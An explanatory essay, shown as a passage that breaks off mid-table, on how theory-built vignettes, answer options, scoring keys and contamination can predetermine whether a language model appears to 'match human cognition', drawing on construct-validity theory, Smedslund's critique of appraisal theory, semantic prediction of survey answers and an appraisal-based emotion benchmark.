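# When psychological test materials decide in advance that a language model will match human cognition

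## How test materials can settle a result before the model answers

Psychologists can't directly observe things like anger, conformity or moral judgement, so they infer them from what people say and do. In recent years researchers have given psychological tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text to predict the next word. They usually give the model short stories and questions from a psychological study and count how often its answers match people's answers or a theory's prediction. They often report a high count as a finding that the model "matches human cognition", but how well the count supports that finding depends a good deal on how the stories were written.

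In an invented test item, Dana has wanted for years to be head gardener at a botanical garden. She applies, but the panel turns her down, and she thinks the decision is unfair. The model must then say whether Dana feels angry or joyful.

Almost any reader will choose "angry", and so will almost any current language model. The item is based on appraisal theory, which holds that a person's evaluation of an event (her appraisal) determines her emotion. She evaluates whether she wanted the event, whether it was fair, and whether she had any control over it. The story states Dana's appraisals: she wanted the job, did not get it, and thinks the refusal was unfair. In appraisal theory, this combination typically produces anger. The writer has already put the steps leading to the answer in the story, so the model only has to read them. It may not need to do even that. "Unfair" appears with "angry"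 far more often than with "joyful" in ordinary English, so a program that only counted which words occur together would probably pass too. Researchers can run a simple system like that, called a shallow baseline, on the same materials to see how often it matches the human answers.

### Constructs, labels and keys

Anger is a construct, a psychological property that researchers infer from responses because they cannot observe it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called a construct a "postulated attribute of people" that shows in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct it is named for. Dana's story clearly has face validity, meaning that it looks like a plausible test, but that is not enough to establish construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues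 (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat face validity as one consideration among several for language-model benchmarks. They also ask whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon (content validity), and whether scores correlate with tests of similar things and only with those (convergent and discriminant validity).

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this extra work with an imagined test X, whose score correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims,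 though it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. For a language model, the obvious rival explanation of a good score is that the model reads well, and Dana's story can't rule this out because a model that only reads well would also get a good score.

A vignette is a short written scenario, like Dana's, that a person or a model responds to. A vignette, question or answer option is a theory-built stimulus if its author chose the content by following a psychological theory. A label is a word from the theory attached to the material. It can be an answer option ("angry"), a category that researchers assign to an item ("anger story"), or the name of the experiment. The scoring key is the rule for which answer counts as correct or humanlike.

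Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which human participants can work out what the experimenter is testing and which response the experimenter expects. These cues include campus rumours, the laboratory setting and the procedure itself. Orne saw participants as problem solvers who try to work out what the experiment is for and how they can help it produce the expected result.

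### Five places where the theory can get in

The wording of the scenario is the most obvious way test materials can settle a result in advance, and Dana's story is an extreme case. Experimental manipulations can do the same. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language-model research in psychology, considers a researcher who creates "social pressure" by writing "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" The model may well move towards X. Conformity in people involves status, the need to belong and avoiding ostracism, but the model's shift may come simply from how texts tend to continue after a sentence about everyone agreeing.

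Scenarios do not always settle the result, though, because a model can infer things the researcher never stated. Lin also describes work by Gui and Toubia in which a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed as well, which produced an implausible demand curve where purchases at first rose with the price.

The answer options can also settle a result in advance. If the only choices are "angry" and "joyful", one fits the story and the other is absurd, whereas more than one might fit if the choices are "angry", "sad", "ashamed" and "relieved". Even the way options are labeled can change a result for reasons unrelated to any theory. Lin reports that when Oh and Demberg renamed the choices in a set of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the models' moral preferences reversed.

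The faux pas test shows how a bad scoring key can reward a model's habit. In the test, a character says something tactless and the respondent must judge whether the character knew better. In the standard stories, the right answer is that the character did not know. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, did poorly on most tests of reasoning about other minds, yet it beat both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 on this one. Strachan and colleagues, whose study Lin recounts, found that the model leaned towards "didn't know" whatever the story, an answer the key always marked correct. When the researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model failed to adjust.

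The way a personality questionnaire is scored can make a model look "humanlike" even if it ignores the questions. Many items are reverse-keyed, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. If a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item, and half the items are reverse-keyed, scoring turns half of the 4s into 2s and the average is 3. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score falls within the human range.

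That example depends on the choice of human comparison as much as on the key. Averages are easy to match. Bisbee and colleagues, again in Lin's account, found that ChatGPT reproduced average political attitudes, but its answers varied less than people's and some of the relationships between them ran in the opposite direction. A researcher who compared only the averages would have reported success. The meaning of a match also depends on what the human participants did. In a vignette study, they have usually only read about an event such as being turned down for a job, not experienced it. If the target is the most common human answer, a match means that the model, as one reader, gave the same answer about Dana as the largest group of human readers. If the target is the theory's own prediction, with no human data, the match is with the theory and not with people's answers.

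Finally, the training data can settle a result in advance if they contain the test material or descriptions of its expected results. This is called contamination. Items from well-known personality questionnaires appear word for word on the web, and textbooks report the results of famous experiments. This resembles the campus rumours about experiments that Orne described, except that a model may have taken in all of them.

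Orne also proposed a control in which researchers show people the materials and explain the procedure, but don't put them through it. The researchers then ask them to respond as though they had been through it. If their answers resemble those of real participants, the cues alone might account for the original effect. A language model answering a vignette is in much the same position as these control subjects.

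### How much should agreement count?

A little arithmetic helps here. Take two hypotheses, that the model has the construct and that it only reads the text well. Ask how probable agreement is under each, and divide:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement, if the model has the construct) ÷ P(agreement, if the model only reads the text)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. In this invented example, the odds that the model has the construct start out even. On an item like Dana's, a model with the construct might agree with people 95% of the time and a mere reader 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a match raises belief that the model has the construct from 50% to about 51%. On an item where a mere reader would give the humanlike answer only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, and the same match raises belief to about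 83%. The match on the second item is stronger evidence because a model without the construct would be much less likely to produce it.

On the easy item, a model with the construct disagrees 5% of the time and a mere reader 10%, so a mismatch lowers belief from 50% to about 33%. An easy item can therefore lower belief in the claim more than it can raise it. On the harder item, a mismatch would lower belief to about 6%. These figures assume that a model with the construct seldom fails for an unrelated reason, which is not always true. GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test when asked "Did they know?" but well when asked whether it was more likely that they knew or didn't know. It had done badly because it was reluctant to commit to an answer without high certainty.

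Adding more items like Dana's provides little extra evidence because the items are not independent. If they were, twenty matches would raise belief from 50% to about 75%. But a model that reads one such story well will read the other nineteen well, so the rival hypothesis explains twenty matches almost as easily as one. Lin notes that a thousand outputs from one model are not equivalent to a thousand participants, so running the same item a thousand times is no better.

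Sühr and colleagues make the same point in terms of risk. Following Meehl, they say researchers should put a theory in "grave danger" of refutation, and they argue that comparing a model's average personality score with the human average puts the claim that the model has the trait in hardly any. One of their comparisons is to saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. These maps looked convincing for some time, until Adebayo and colleagues produced similar-looking ones from networks with random weights. That test checked whether the same evidence would appear even if the claim were false, which researchers who report agreement often don't check.

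The top half is somewhat suspect too. To say that a model with the construct would agree 95% of the time, we need some idea of how a language model with anger, for example, would answer questions about Dana. Nobody has a settled account of that, and it is also unclear what "has the construct" means.

### Three claims under one phrase

"Matches human cognition" can mean that the model predicts human answers, which may be all that somebody needs when trying out a draft questionnaire before paying for participants. Circular materials, whose wording fixes the answer, weaken this claim only slightly, because if real people gave those answers then the prediction was right, however the model arrived at it. But success on such items is a poor guide to how the model will do on items whose wording leaves the answer open. The model also has to predict more than the typical answer. Lin cites Aher and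 colleagues, whose simulated participants reproduced human behaviour in bargaining games. They did not reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people's independent errors cancel out, because their errors were not independent.

The phrase can also mean that the model knows what people believe about the construct, such as that people who feel cheated tend to get angry. This is real knowledge, and Dana's story is a fair but very easy test of it. The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale is a harder test, and Elyoseph and colleagues found that ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on it. Lin seems right to interpret that result as skill in describing emotions, which is useful and which many people lack.

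The phrase can also mean that the model has the construct, so that something in it works the way anger or conformity works in people. Circularity harms this claim most, because a model can get every answer right just by knowing what people believe about anger. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example prompt "Describe how a highly conscientious person would organize their week," which blurs the difference between knowing about a trait and having it. A good answer shows that the model knows what conscientiousness looks like and can follow an instruction, but not whether the model is itself conscientious in any sense.

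Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls inferring shared mechanisms from correlated answers the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. A related paper, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes functional equivalence, which concerns outputs, from mechanistic equivalence, which concerns the processes behind them. Different claims therefore need different evidence. In Lin's workflow, a model that sorts texts into categories has to be reliable and accurate, while one proposed as a model of the human mind also needs causal tests, in which researchers disable or edit an internal component and check that behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

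### What it would take to have the construct

Psychologists disagree about what validity is, and the disagreement affects what a language model's results could show. Cronbach and Meehl held that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. Its laws connect constructs with each other and with things one can observe, and at least some of them must involve observation. On this view, anxiety is whatever has a certain place in a network that includes threats, sweating palms and tense behaviour. Researchers can adopt a construct if its network keeps predicting well, but they never prove the construct correct.

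This account allows researchers to build a test from a theory, which is how they connect a network to data. The problem comes when the link between construct and answer holds because of what the words mean. No observation can then count against the link, so none can support it. The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund made this complaint about much of psychology long before language models.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler and more demanding standard, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Dana's item does badly by this standard. If we change "unfair" to "entirely fair" and add that Dana had come to dread the job, the model's answer will change, but we varied the text, and nobody has shown that any anger of the model's own varied with it. In a third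 tradition, which Messick and Kane developed, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score.

Sühr and colleagues think that giving human tests to models goes wrong before any of this. Put a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, they suggest, and it may return a number, but if the number is zero nobody concludes that the robot has died. To treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is, in their words, an "ontological error". Test makers calibrate an instrument on a particular population, and a language model does not belong to it. Their formal version uses a standard equation for the answer to item *i*:

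X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait, λ_i is how strongly the answer to item i reflects it, α_i is the item's baseline and ε_i is noise. Measurement invariance means that, for a given level of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same in both groups. If λ_i differs between people and models, equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait. The available evidence suggests such differences exist. Lin cites models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and analyses in which the human five-factor structure fits models' answers poorly.

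Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models lack personality; researchers can only test whether the human measurement model accounts for their answers. Lin is sceptical on similar grounds, because anxiety in people presupposes experience of time, a persisting self and a body that threats can hurt, and nobody has established these for current models. Lin wants researchers to name what they measured, such as "response-organization tendency", and to use "conscientiousness" only when they have shown equivalence. But Lin also reports evidence against abandoning human constructs altogether. When Ye and colleagues inferred values from models' free writing instead of questionnaire answers, the value profiles largely reproduced the structure described in Schwartz's theory of human values. Some of the earlier failures may therefore be due to the questionnaire format.

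Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends starting from human constructs. He argues that the public will hear "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so it is better to begin with the human network, test the model against all of it, and revise the network where the model doesn't fit. This is easier with models than with people because the same model can take any number of tests. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which go together in people, Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first. He finds Borsboom's account too demanding for language models because it requires the construct to exist inside the system, and research on models' internal mechanisms has so far mostly explained narrow behaviours.

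This disagreement affects the starting odds in the calculation above. Someone who agrees with Lin about anxiety might start at 1% instead of 50%, and even the harder item, with its ratio of 4.75, would raise that only to about 5%. Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of examples. Freiesleben works with reasoning, which people define largely by what a reasoner can do, so a broad enough pattern of performance could come close to showing that a model reasons, whereas anxiety and anger seem to require more than performance. Conformity and moral judgement fall in between, and a researcher who tests a model for either has to decide whether the word means a pattern of answers or whatever produces that pattern in people.

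## Earlier cases from research on people: emotion stories and workplace questionnaires

Psychologists were arguing about circular test materials long before anyone gave a psychological test to a language model. They argued about emotion studies in which people read short stories and reported what they or the characters would feel. They also argued about workplace questionnaires, after researchers found that a computer could work out much of the pattern in people's answers from the wording of the questions.

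### Emotion in stories and in life

In 1993 the psychologists Smith and Lazarus tested appraisal theory by asking people to imagine themselves in written scenarios. They wrote each scenario's opening to encourage appraisals that should lead to anger or sadness, then continued the story with events meant to encourage the appraisals for anger, guilt, fear or sadness. After each part, participants answered questions about how they appraised the situation and what they felt, as Chris Evans explains in *Appraisal* (Society for Psychotherapy Research U.K., 1995), a review of the journal issue that published the experiment. The answers largely fitted the theory for anger, guilt and fear, but less well for sadness.

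In the same issue, Brian Parkinson and Antony Manstead criticised two recent studies that used text to manipulate emotion. They thought researchers were treating social life as comparable to reading a story. Smith and Lazarus had asked people to imagine themselves in the story, while others had used stories about somebody else. In a 1991 study by Ira Roseman, for example, readers judged the characters' emotional reactions.

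Parkinson and Manstead argued that people in real situations don't always need words or other symbols to become emotional, but a reader has nothing else to go on. Someone who has just been turned down for a job is also involved in the event, while a reader only observes it. People also often work out what they think of an event by talking to others. Dana, the gardener in the invented test item, might first feel disappointed, complain to a colleague who says the panel always favours outsiders, and only then get angry. A story that states that she thinks the decision is unfair leaves out how she came to think so. Parkinson and Manstead concluded that story experiments exaggerate how far emotion depends on private, abstract reasoning. They compared appraisal researchers to physicists who study the lichen on the outside of a particle accelerator. In Evans's account, they thought story experiments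 mostly revealed how people use language to describe and justify emotions.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by not using stories. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008) asked 33 people to record their emotions nine times a day for two weeks, together with the appraisals that Smith and Lazarus had linked to each emotion. The links that the theory predicted were stronger than the others. The participants were living through the events themselves, so the complaint about onlookers doesn't apply. But each participant reported both the appraisal and the emotion, in words, at the same time. Someone who has just reported being wronged may report anger partly because "anger" is the usual word for how wronged people feel.

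Nico Frijda, a founder of appraisal theory and the editor of the 1993 issue, argued that the usual methods had revealed how people elaborate their emotions when they talk about them, and that the appraisals that come before an emotion are probably very simple. He also had data that contradicted the theory, in which people often reported guilt about events without reporting that they had caused them. One woman still felt guilty about having left for school without saying goodbye to her father, who died suddenly that day. Guilt stories written from appraisal theory would make the character responsible for the harm, so they would never include a case like hers.

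### Hypotheses that are true because of what their words mean

Jan Smedslund's complaint went further, because it applied to real events as well as stories. One example is the claim that people are surprised if and only if they experience something unexpected, which is just what "surprised" means. A researcher could still arrange unexpected events, ask people whether they felt surprised, and get a very strong result. If a participant said that she wasn't surprised, the researcher would conclude that she had expected the event after all, or had misunderstood the question.

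Smedslund called research of this kind "pseudoempirical". *Emotion, Meaning, and Appraisal Theory* (McEachrane, 2009) reports that he defined a proposition as pseudoempirical if the researcher believes it could turn out either true or false, when it actually follows from generally acceptable axioms about what psychological words mean. As a practical criterion, Smedslund proposed asking whether all competent speakers would agree that the proposition is true and find its denial contradictory or senseless.

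Smedslund applied this to a good deal of psychology. In 1978 he described Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, which is about people's beliefs in what they can do, as a set of common-sense theorems. In 1994 he analysed five published social psychology experiments and separated the empirical parts of their hypotheses from the nonempirical parts, so he accepted that one hypothesis can contain both. Pedersen (2004), in *Discovering Jan Smedslund's psychologic*, tried the method on two articles chosen at random. One was on whether kindergarten children's awareness of speech sounds predicts how well they later read, and the other was on how people's own motives affect their intentions to exercise. Pedersen found the method useful for making hypotheses explicit and uncovering necessary relationships, but thought that its rigid definitions made it less flexible and that it could not replace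 empirical research. The reading study, for example, needs data because no definition guarantees that a child who can pick out speech sounds will later read well. In the exercise study, however, wanting to exercise and intending to exercise are already close in meaning.

Frijda's *The laws of emotion* (1988) proposed a set of laws that he regarded as primarily empirical regularities. Under the law of concern, for example, emotions arise from events that matter to a person's goals. Under the law of hedonic asymmetry, pleasure fades if nothing changes, while pain can persist. Smedslund replied in 1992 that all twelve of Frijda's laws follow from plausible definitions, together with assumptions that nobody could meaningfully deny. If so, testing the laws can show only whether the researchers' procedures were adequate, just as a surveyor who measures the angles of a flat triangle and gets a total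 of 190 degrees learns only that her measurement was faulty.

Smedslund's argument seems much better for some of these laws than for others. It is hard to imagine someone feeling strongly about something that didn't matter to them at all. But nothing in the word "pain" seems to imply that pain lasts longer than pleasure, and we can easily imagine creatures for whom it doesn't.

Frijda did not accept that the matter was one of definition. In a 2001 chapter that McEachrane discusses, Frijda and Marcel Zeelenberg argued that in an empirical test, the appraisal must clearly come before the emotion, and researchers must measure the emotion by something logically independent of the appraisal. They suggested measuring feelings of pleasure and pain, bodily and expressive reactions, and readiness to act. McEachrane objects that none of these need be emotional. A person can have a chronic backache,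 jerk at the prick of a needle or get ready to go to dinner without any particular emotion. That is a fair point about identifying emotions, but researchers would still need evidence to find out whether people who think a decision is unfair have faster heartbeats or are readier to protest, because the definitions of the words don't settle that.

Lazarus answered the charge differently, holding that the link between appraisal and emotion is both logical and causal. He said he preferred to regard it as testable by observation, "whatever the philosophical dogma". McEachrane reasonably replies that this does not explain how a link that is part of the meaning of the word "sad" could also be a discovery about sadness.

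McEachrane agrees with Smedslund that appraisal theory is pseudoempirical but rejects his axioms, as do several other critics, including Parrott and Harré, and Shotter. One axiom is that a person is angry at someone if and only if she believes that this someone has, intentionally or through neglect, treated a person she cares for without respect, and she has not forgiven it. McEachrane points out that people also get angry at the weather, at a sharp stone they have stepped on, and at others for having poor taste. Dana fits the axiom fairly well if she counts herself among the people she cares for. But her story does not mention forgiveness, so "angry" does not strictly follow even by Smedslund's standard. It is still by far the best of the answers offered, which is enough for a multiple-choice item.

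An experiment by Roseman and Andreas Evdokas (2004) gives some idea of how much the meanings of words determine in advance. They told some participants that they would definitely or probably taste delicious food in a New York restaurant, and others that they would definitely or probably avoid tasting a food they hated in a laboratory. As predicted, people who expected the restaurant food felt more joy, those who were sure of avoiding the hated food felt the most relief, and those who would probably get the restaurant food felt fairly hopeful. But those who would probably avoid the hated food reported little hope and some sadness, which contradicted the prediction.

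McEachrane holds that the meanings of "joy", "relief" and "hope" account for all of this, and explains the failure by saying that sadness or fear is likely to tarnish hope of escaping something unpleasant. But McEachrane offered this explanation after the result was known. Although the meaning of "hope" rules out hoping for something one thinks impossible, it doesn't determine how much hope a person feels about probably avoiding a nasty meal. So materials built from a theory can produce disagreement even where the theory's terms are close to ordinary definitions. Smith and Lazarus's weak result for sadness is less clear, because they attribute it partly to a manipulation that failed to produce the intended appraisals. Smedslund said researchers would have to treat contrary evidence this way, but Smith and Lazarus could check their explanation because they had asked participants about their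 appraisals.

### Predicting survey answers from the questions

Smedslund and his critics had no way to measure how strongly a question's wording favours a particular answer. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) used computers to approach this problem in questionnaires about leadership and work. Someone who agrees that "Today is Monday" will almost certainly agree that "Tomorrow is Tuesday", and someone who agrees that "I like to work here" will probably agree that "I do not want to quit this job". If many questions in a survey are linked like this, the answers will be correlated, and a researcher may mistake the correlations for a discovery about workplaces. Arnulf and colleagues call this account the semantic theory of survey response.

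They measured similarity of meaning with two algorithms that are simple by today's standards. Latent semantic analysis starts from a large table, A, that records how often each word occurs in each of many documents. It then approximates the table with far fewer dimensions:

A ≈ U_k S_k V_kᵀ

Here U_k contains each word's position in k dimensions, V_k contains each document's position, and S_k contains the importance of each dimension. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together even if they never occur in the same text. A survey question's position is calculated from its words, and the cosine of the angle between two questions measures their similarity. "Doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" score .80 although they have no words in common, while "the radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" score .01. Arnulf and colleagues built three such spaces from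 business magazines, newspapers and press releases totaling about 300 million words.

The other algorithm, called MI, uses WordNet, a database in which linguists arranged 147,278 words by meaning. For each word w in one sentence it finds the most similar word in the other, and it gives rare words more weight (IDF) than common ones:

similarity(S₁, S₂) = ½ × [weighted average of maxSim(w, S₂) for words in S₁ + weighted average of maxSim(w, S₁) for words in S₂]

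Neither algorithm uses any information about how people answer surveys. The main questionnaire was the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, in which employees rate their boss and the results the boss achieves. It has 45 items, which make 990 pairs. For each pair, Arnulf and colleagues had the similarity scores and the correlation between people's actual answers, and they calculated how well the similarities accounted for the correlations:

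R² = 1 − Σ(r_ij − r̂_ij)² ÷ Σ(r_ij − r̄)²

In this formula, r_ij is the observed correlation between items i and j, r̂_ij is the correlation predicted from their similarity, and r̄ is the average of all the observed correlations. An R² of .79 means that similarity accounts for 79% of the variation in the observed correlations, not that the algorithms predicted 79% of the answers. The wording of the items can't show whether a given employee likes her boss. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* likewise states that the theory predicts relations between items and not the level of the scores.

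Arnulf and colleagues repeated the analysis in four Norwegian samples, and then added information about which scale each item belonged to:

| People who answered | What the survey measured | Explained by similarity | With scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 at a financial company | Leadership and its results | 79% | 86% |
| 255 at a government research agency | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
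| 981 in the armed forces | Three theories of leadership, job attitudes and work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business school students | Personality | 0.4% | – |

The respondents answered in Norwegian, while the algorithms worked from English, so the results can't depend on some accident of Norwegian phrasing.

In the research agency, employees with more inspiring bosses reported more effort and better work, but these links were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how motivated the employees were. Researchers usually take this pattern as a sign that leadership works through motivation. The similarity scores fitted the same pattern, even though they were based on the wording of the questions and used no employees' answers. This is understandable, because popular definitions of leadership already refer to motivating people, and "motivation" already refers to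 what makes people act.

### How much of this came from the wording?

Some of the 79% came from the researchers' own knowledge. The algorithms barely distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so they can't detect that a question about an unapproachable boss should correlate negatively with one about a good boss. In the financial company, 264 of the 990 correlations were negative. Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs should be negative, mostly those pairing a question about passive or absent leadership with one about anything else, and they correctly identified 255. This step probably contributed a lot to the result, since the largest difference to explain was between positive and negative correlations. The criticism of the survey still stands, because any reader could have assigned the same signs from the questions alone.

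The researchers calculated the similarities before surveying anyone, but they needed the survey data to work out how to convert a similarity of, say, .6 into a correlation, so it is also too strong to say that they predicted the correlations in advance. The higher figures, in the last column of the table, are less impressive than they look. Arnulf and colleagues report that, with scale membership added, the predicted average correlations between scales were identical to the observed ones. But a regression with a separate term for each pair of scales will always match the average for each pair exactly, whatever the items mean.

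Predictions based on similarity alone were also sometimes wrong. One scale describes bosses who actively watch for errors. Its wording resembles that of the questions about good results, so the predicted correlation was .42, but the employees' answers correlated only .16. In the armed forces, the predicted correlations between leadership and work outcomes averaged about .27, but the real average was .16. This is probably because employees rated their boss on leadership but themselves on effort and quality, and people do not judge their own effort by how considerate their boss is, even when the questions sound alike. In the financial company, every question was about the same boss, which may partly explain why the predictions were so much more accurate there.

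Personality was the exception. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because designers of personality tests often avoid near-synonyms and choose items from a wide range of behaviour. People who like crowded parties may also tend to feel energetic, for instance, but neither statement implies the other. The students' answers still showed the usual five factors clearly, so the algorithms missed a lot of order in them. There was also less to predict, as the average correlations between and within the five factors ran only from −.10 to .28, compared with −.36 to .60 in the leadership survey. Arnulf and colleagues also suggest that questions about concrete behaviour may be less vulnerable than questions about abstract ideas such as leadership. This would make personality tests better evidence that people differ in ways the wording did not already imply, but it doesn't show that the tests measure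 what they were designed to measure.

Better algorithms may narrow the gap. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, in *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), review a decade of this research and list work on personality scales among the areas where text methods have since had some success. They also report that a person's first four or five answers to the leadership questionnaire predict the next 40 fairly precisely. In their view, Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network of laws is often just a network of meanings. The title refers to this difference, since a menu describes food but is not food. They connect this with Smedslund and colleagues' finding that psychological studies have explained a constant average of 42% of the variance since 1956, and argue that the conventions for validating constructs keep the figure there.

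According to the review, algorithms can predict 80 to 90% of human response patterns. That figure is roughly right for the leadership questionnaire in the financial company, but much too high for the other 2014 surveys if we count only similarity.

A deeper difficulty is that a high similarity score shows that a correlation was predictable from text, but not whether the correlation is true by definition or a fact about the world that many people already know. In one of the review's own examples, Arnulf and colleagues scored the similarity of "The lawn is wet" to three other sentences, and got .80 for "It is raining", .73 for "It is snowing" and .44 for "The sun is shining". They present this as a case where meaning alone predicts what a survey of gardeners would find, but "wet lawn" is not part of the meaning of "rain". Rain makes lawns wet, people write about it, and an algorithm that learns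 from their writing picks up the connection. Questions about bosses and motivation may likewise be similar because good bosses motivate people and journalists have written about it. Smedslund's criterion is better at separating truths by definition from facts about the world, since nobody would find it contradictory to say that it rained and the lawn stayed dry.

### What carries over to language models

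This difficulty matters less for language models than for the study of workplaces. Workplace researchers need to know which of the two explanations is right to decide whether they have learned anything about bosses from a survey. Deciding whether a language model's answers are evidence of a psychological property mainly requires knowing whether the model could have produced them from text, which contains both kinds of connection.

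A current language model is also much better able to use the relations fixed by wording than the algorithms of 2014 were. It has learned from far more than 300 million words of text, and it can tell a sentence from its negation, so nobody has to add the signs by hand. The choice of text still matters. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, found that an algorithm trained on the business press best explained the answers about leadership, while one trained on press releases did best on organisational results. A model trained on both kinds of text and much else should be able to reproduce most relations that the wording fixes, in appraisal stories as well as in questionnaires.

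Suppose a language model filled in the leadership questionnaire a thousand times, each time as a different imaginary employee, and its answers linked inspiring bosses to good results. This would be weak evidence that the model represents workplaces as people do, because in 2014 two simple measures of similarity in wording predicted a correlation of .47, close to the .52 found in employees' answers. Bosses who watch for errors would make a better test. Similarity in wording predicts a correlation of about .42 between these bosses and good results, but employees' answers gave .16. A model that came out near .16 would have matched people where similarity in wording gave the wrong prediction.

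## Emotion scenarios generated from appraisal theory

Smith and Lazarus wrote their emotion stories by hand. Researchers who test language models usually want hundreds of stories, so some have a language model write them to a pattern based on appraisal theory. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) built 1,280 test questions this way in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. They also put the questions to people, whose answers often differed from the theory's predictions.

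The study is about affective cognition, the ability to work out what other people feel from what they want and believe. Short stories suit this purpose better than they suited Smith and Lazarus's. Parkinson and Manstead objected that a reader is only an onlooker, but that matters less here because people also work out what others feel as onlookers.

### Amy applies to college

Gandhi and colleagues began with what they call a causal template, a diagram in which an outcome and two appraisals together cause an emotion. Half of the stories used the appraisals of goal (did the character get what she wanted?) and control (did she think she could influence the result?). The other half used safety and expectedness. Each appraisal could be positive or negative, and before collecting any answers the researchers used appraisal theory to assign an emotion to every combination:

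| Goal and control | Emotion | Safety and expectedness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got what she wanted, had control | Joyful | Safe, expected | Relieved |
| Got what she wanted, no control | Grateful | Safe, unexpected | Surprised |
| Did not get it, had control | Frustrated | Unsafe, expected | Resigned |
| Did not get it, no control | Disappointed | Unsafe, unexpected | Devastated |

A language model then filled in the template. In one background story, Amy is a high school student applying to college, and the model wrote two versions each of her preference, her belief about admissions, and the outcome. She prefers either the local state college or a private liberal arts college. She thinks either that she can influence the admissions decision or that it is mostly random. Either the state college accepts her and the private college rejects her, or the reverse. Combining these gives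 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stories. Amy's emotion in each story came from the table, so the language model didn't have to infer it.

Each story has four parts, including the emotion, and the researchers could omit any one and ask about it. Suppose Amy wants the state college, thinks she can influence the decision, and gets into only the private one. The question might be whether she feels joyful, grateful, frustrated or disappointed. Or the story might say that Amy is joyful about getting into the state college, and the question would be which college she wanted. Eight stories with four questions each make 32 questions per background, and ten backgrounds for each of the two pairs of appraisals make 640. The researchers then added a picture of the character's facial expression to each story and repeated the questions, for a total of 1,280.

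Amy's story reveals less than Dana's, because the reader has to compare what Amy wanted with what she got to work out whether the news was good. The two versions of the outcome contain the same words in a different order, and so do the two versions of what Amy wants, so a program that only counted words could not tell good news from bad. But the story states the appraisal of control outright, as Dana's does, in the sentence "Amy thinks that she can influence the decision of the admission process."

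The emotions in the table are also hard to tell apart, even for the people who made it. Gandhi and colleagues explain the theory with the example of Amy, who thinks she has control over her application and then fails to get into the college she wanted. They write that, according to appraisal theory, she would feel something like disappointment. But their own table lists frustration for that combination and disappointment for people without control.

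### How far people agreed with the theory

Gandhi and colleagues collected answers from 567 native English speakers, about 20 for each question. To measure agreement, they compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the others. On the emotion questions, the two matched 64% of the time in the stories about goals and control, and 69% of the time in the stories about safety and expectedness. Guessing would give 25%.

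They then compared the majority's answers with the emotions they had assigned from the theory. In the stories about safety and expectedness, the two matched only 41% of the time, so someone who answered strictly from the table would have agreed with the majority much less often than an ordinary participant did. The choice of emotion words may partly explain the mismatch. The table assigns "surprised" only to people who unexpectedly turn out to be safe, but people who unexpectedly find themselves in danger are surprised too.

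Because of this result, Gandhi and colleagues stopped using the theory's emotions as the scoring key and scored the models against the most common human answer. With the theory as the key, a model that always predicted the most common human answer would have scored about 41% on these questions, while a model that had memorised the table would have scored 100%.

The change removes the circularity in the scoring key. The theory's predictions could fail, and many did, so a model that agrees with people on these questions is not just agreeing with the theory behind them. But the theory still shapes the scenario text and the answer options. People and models read the same sentences about control and choose from the same four words. Gandhi and colleagues mention that Amy might feel regret if she blamed her own application, but "regretful" was not among the options. When the question is about an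 appraisal or the outcome, the story includes an emotion from the table, even where most readers would have picked a different one.

### What the models' scores mean

Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, all of which are old models by now. These are some of their results for the stories without pictures:

| Question | Appraisals in the story | People's agreement with the majority | A model's agreement with the majority |
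|---|---|---|---|
| Which emotion? | Goal and control | 64% | 62% (Claude) |
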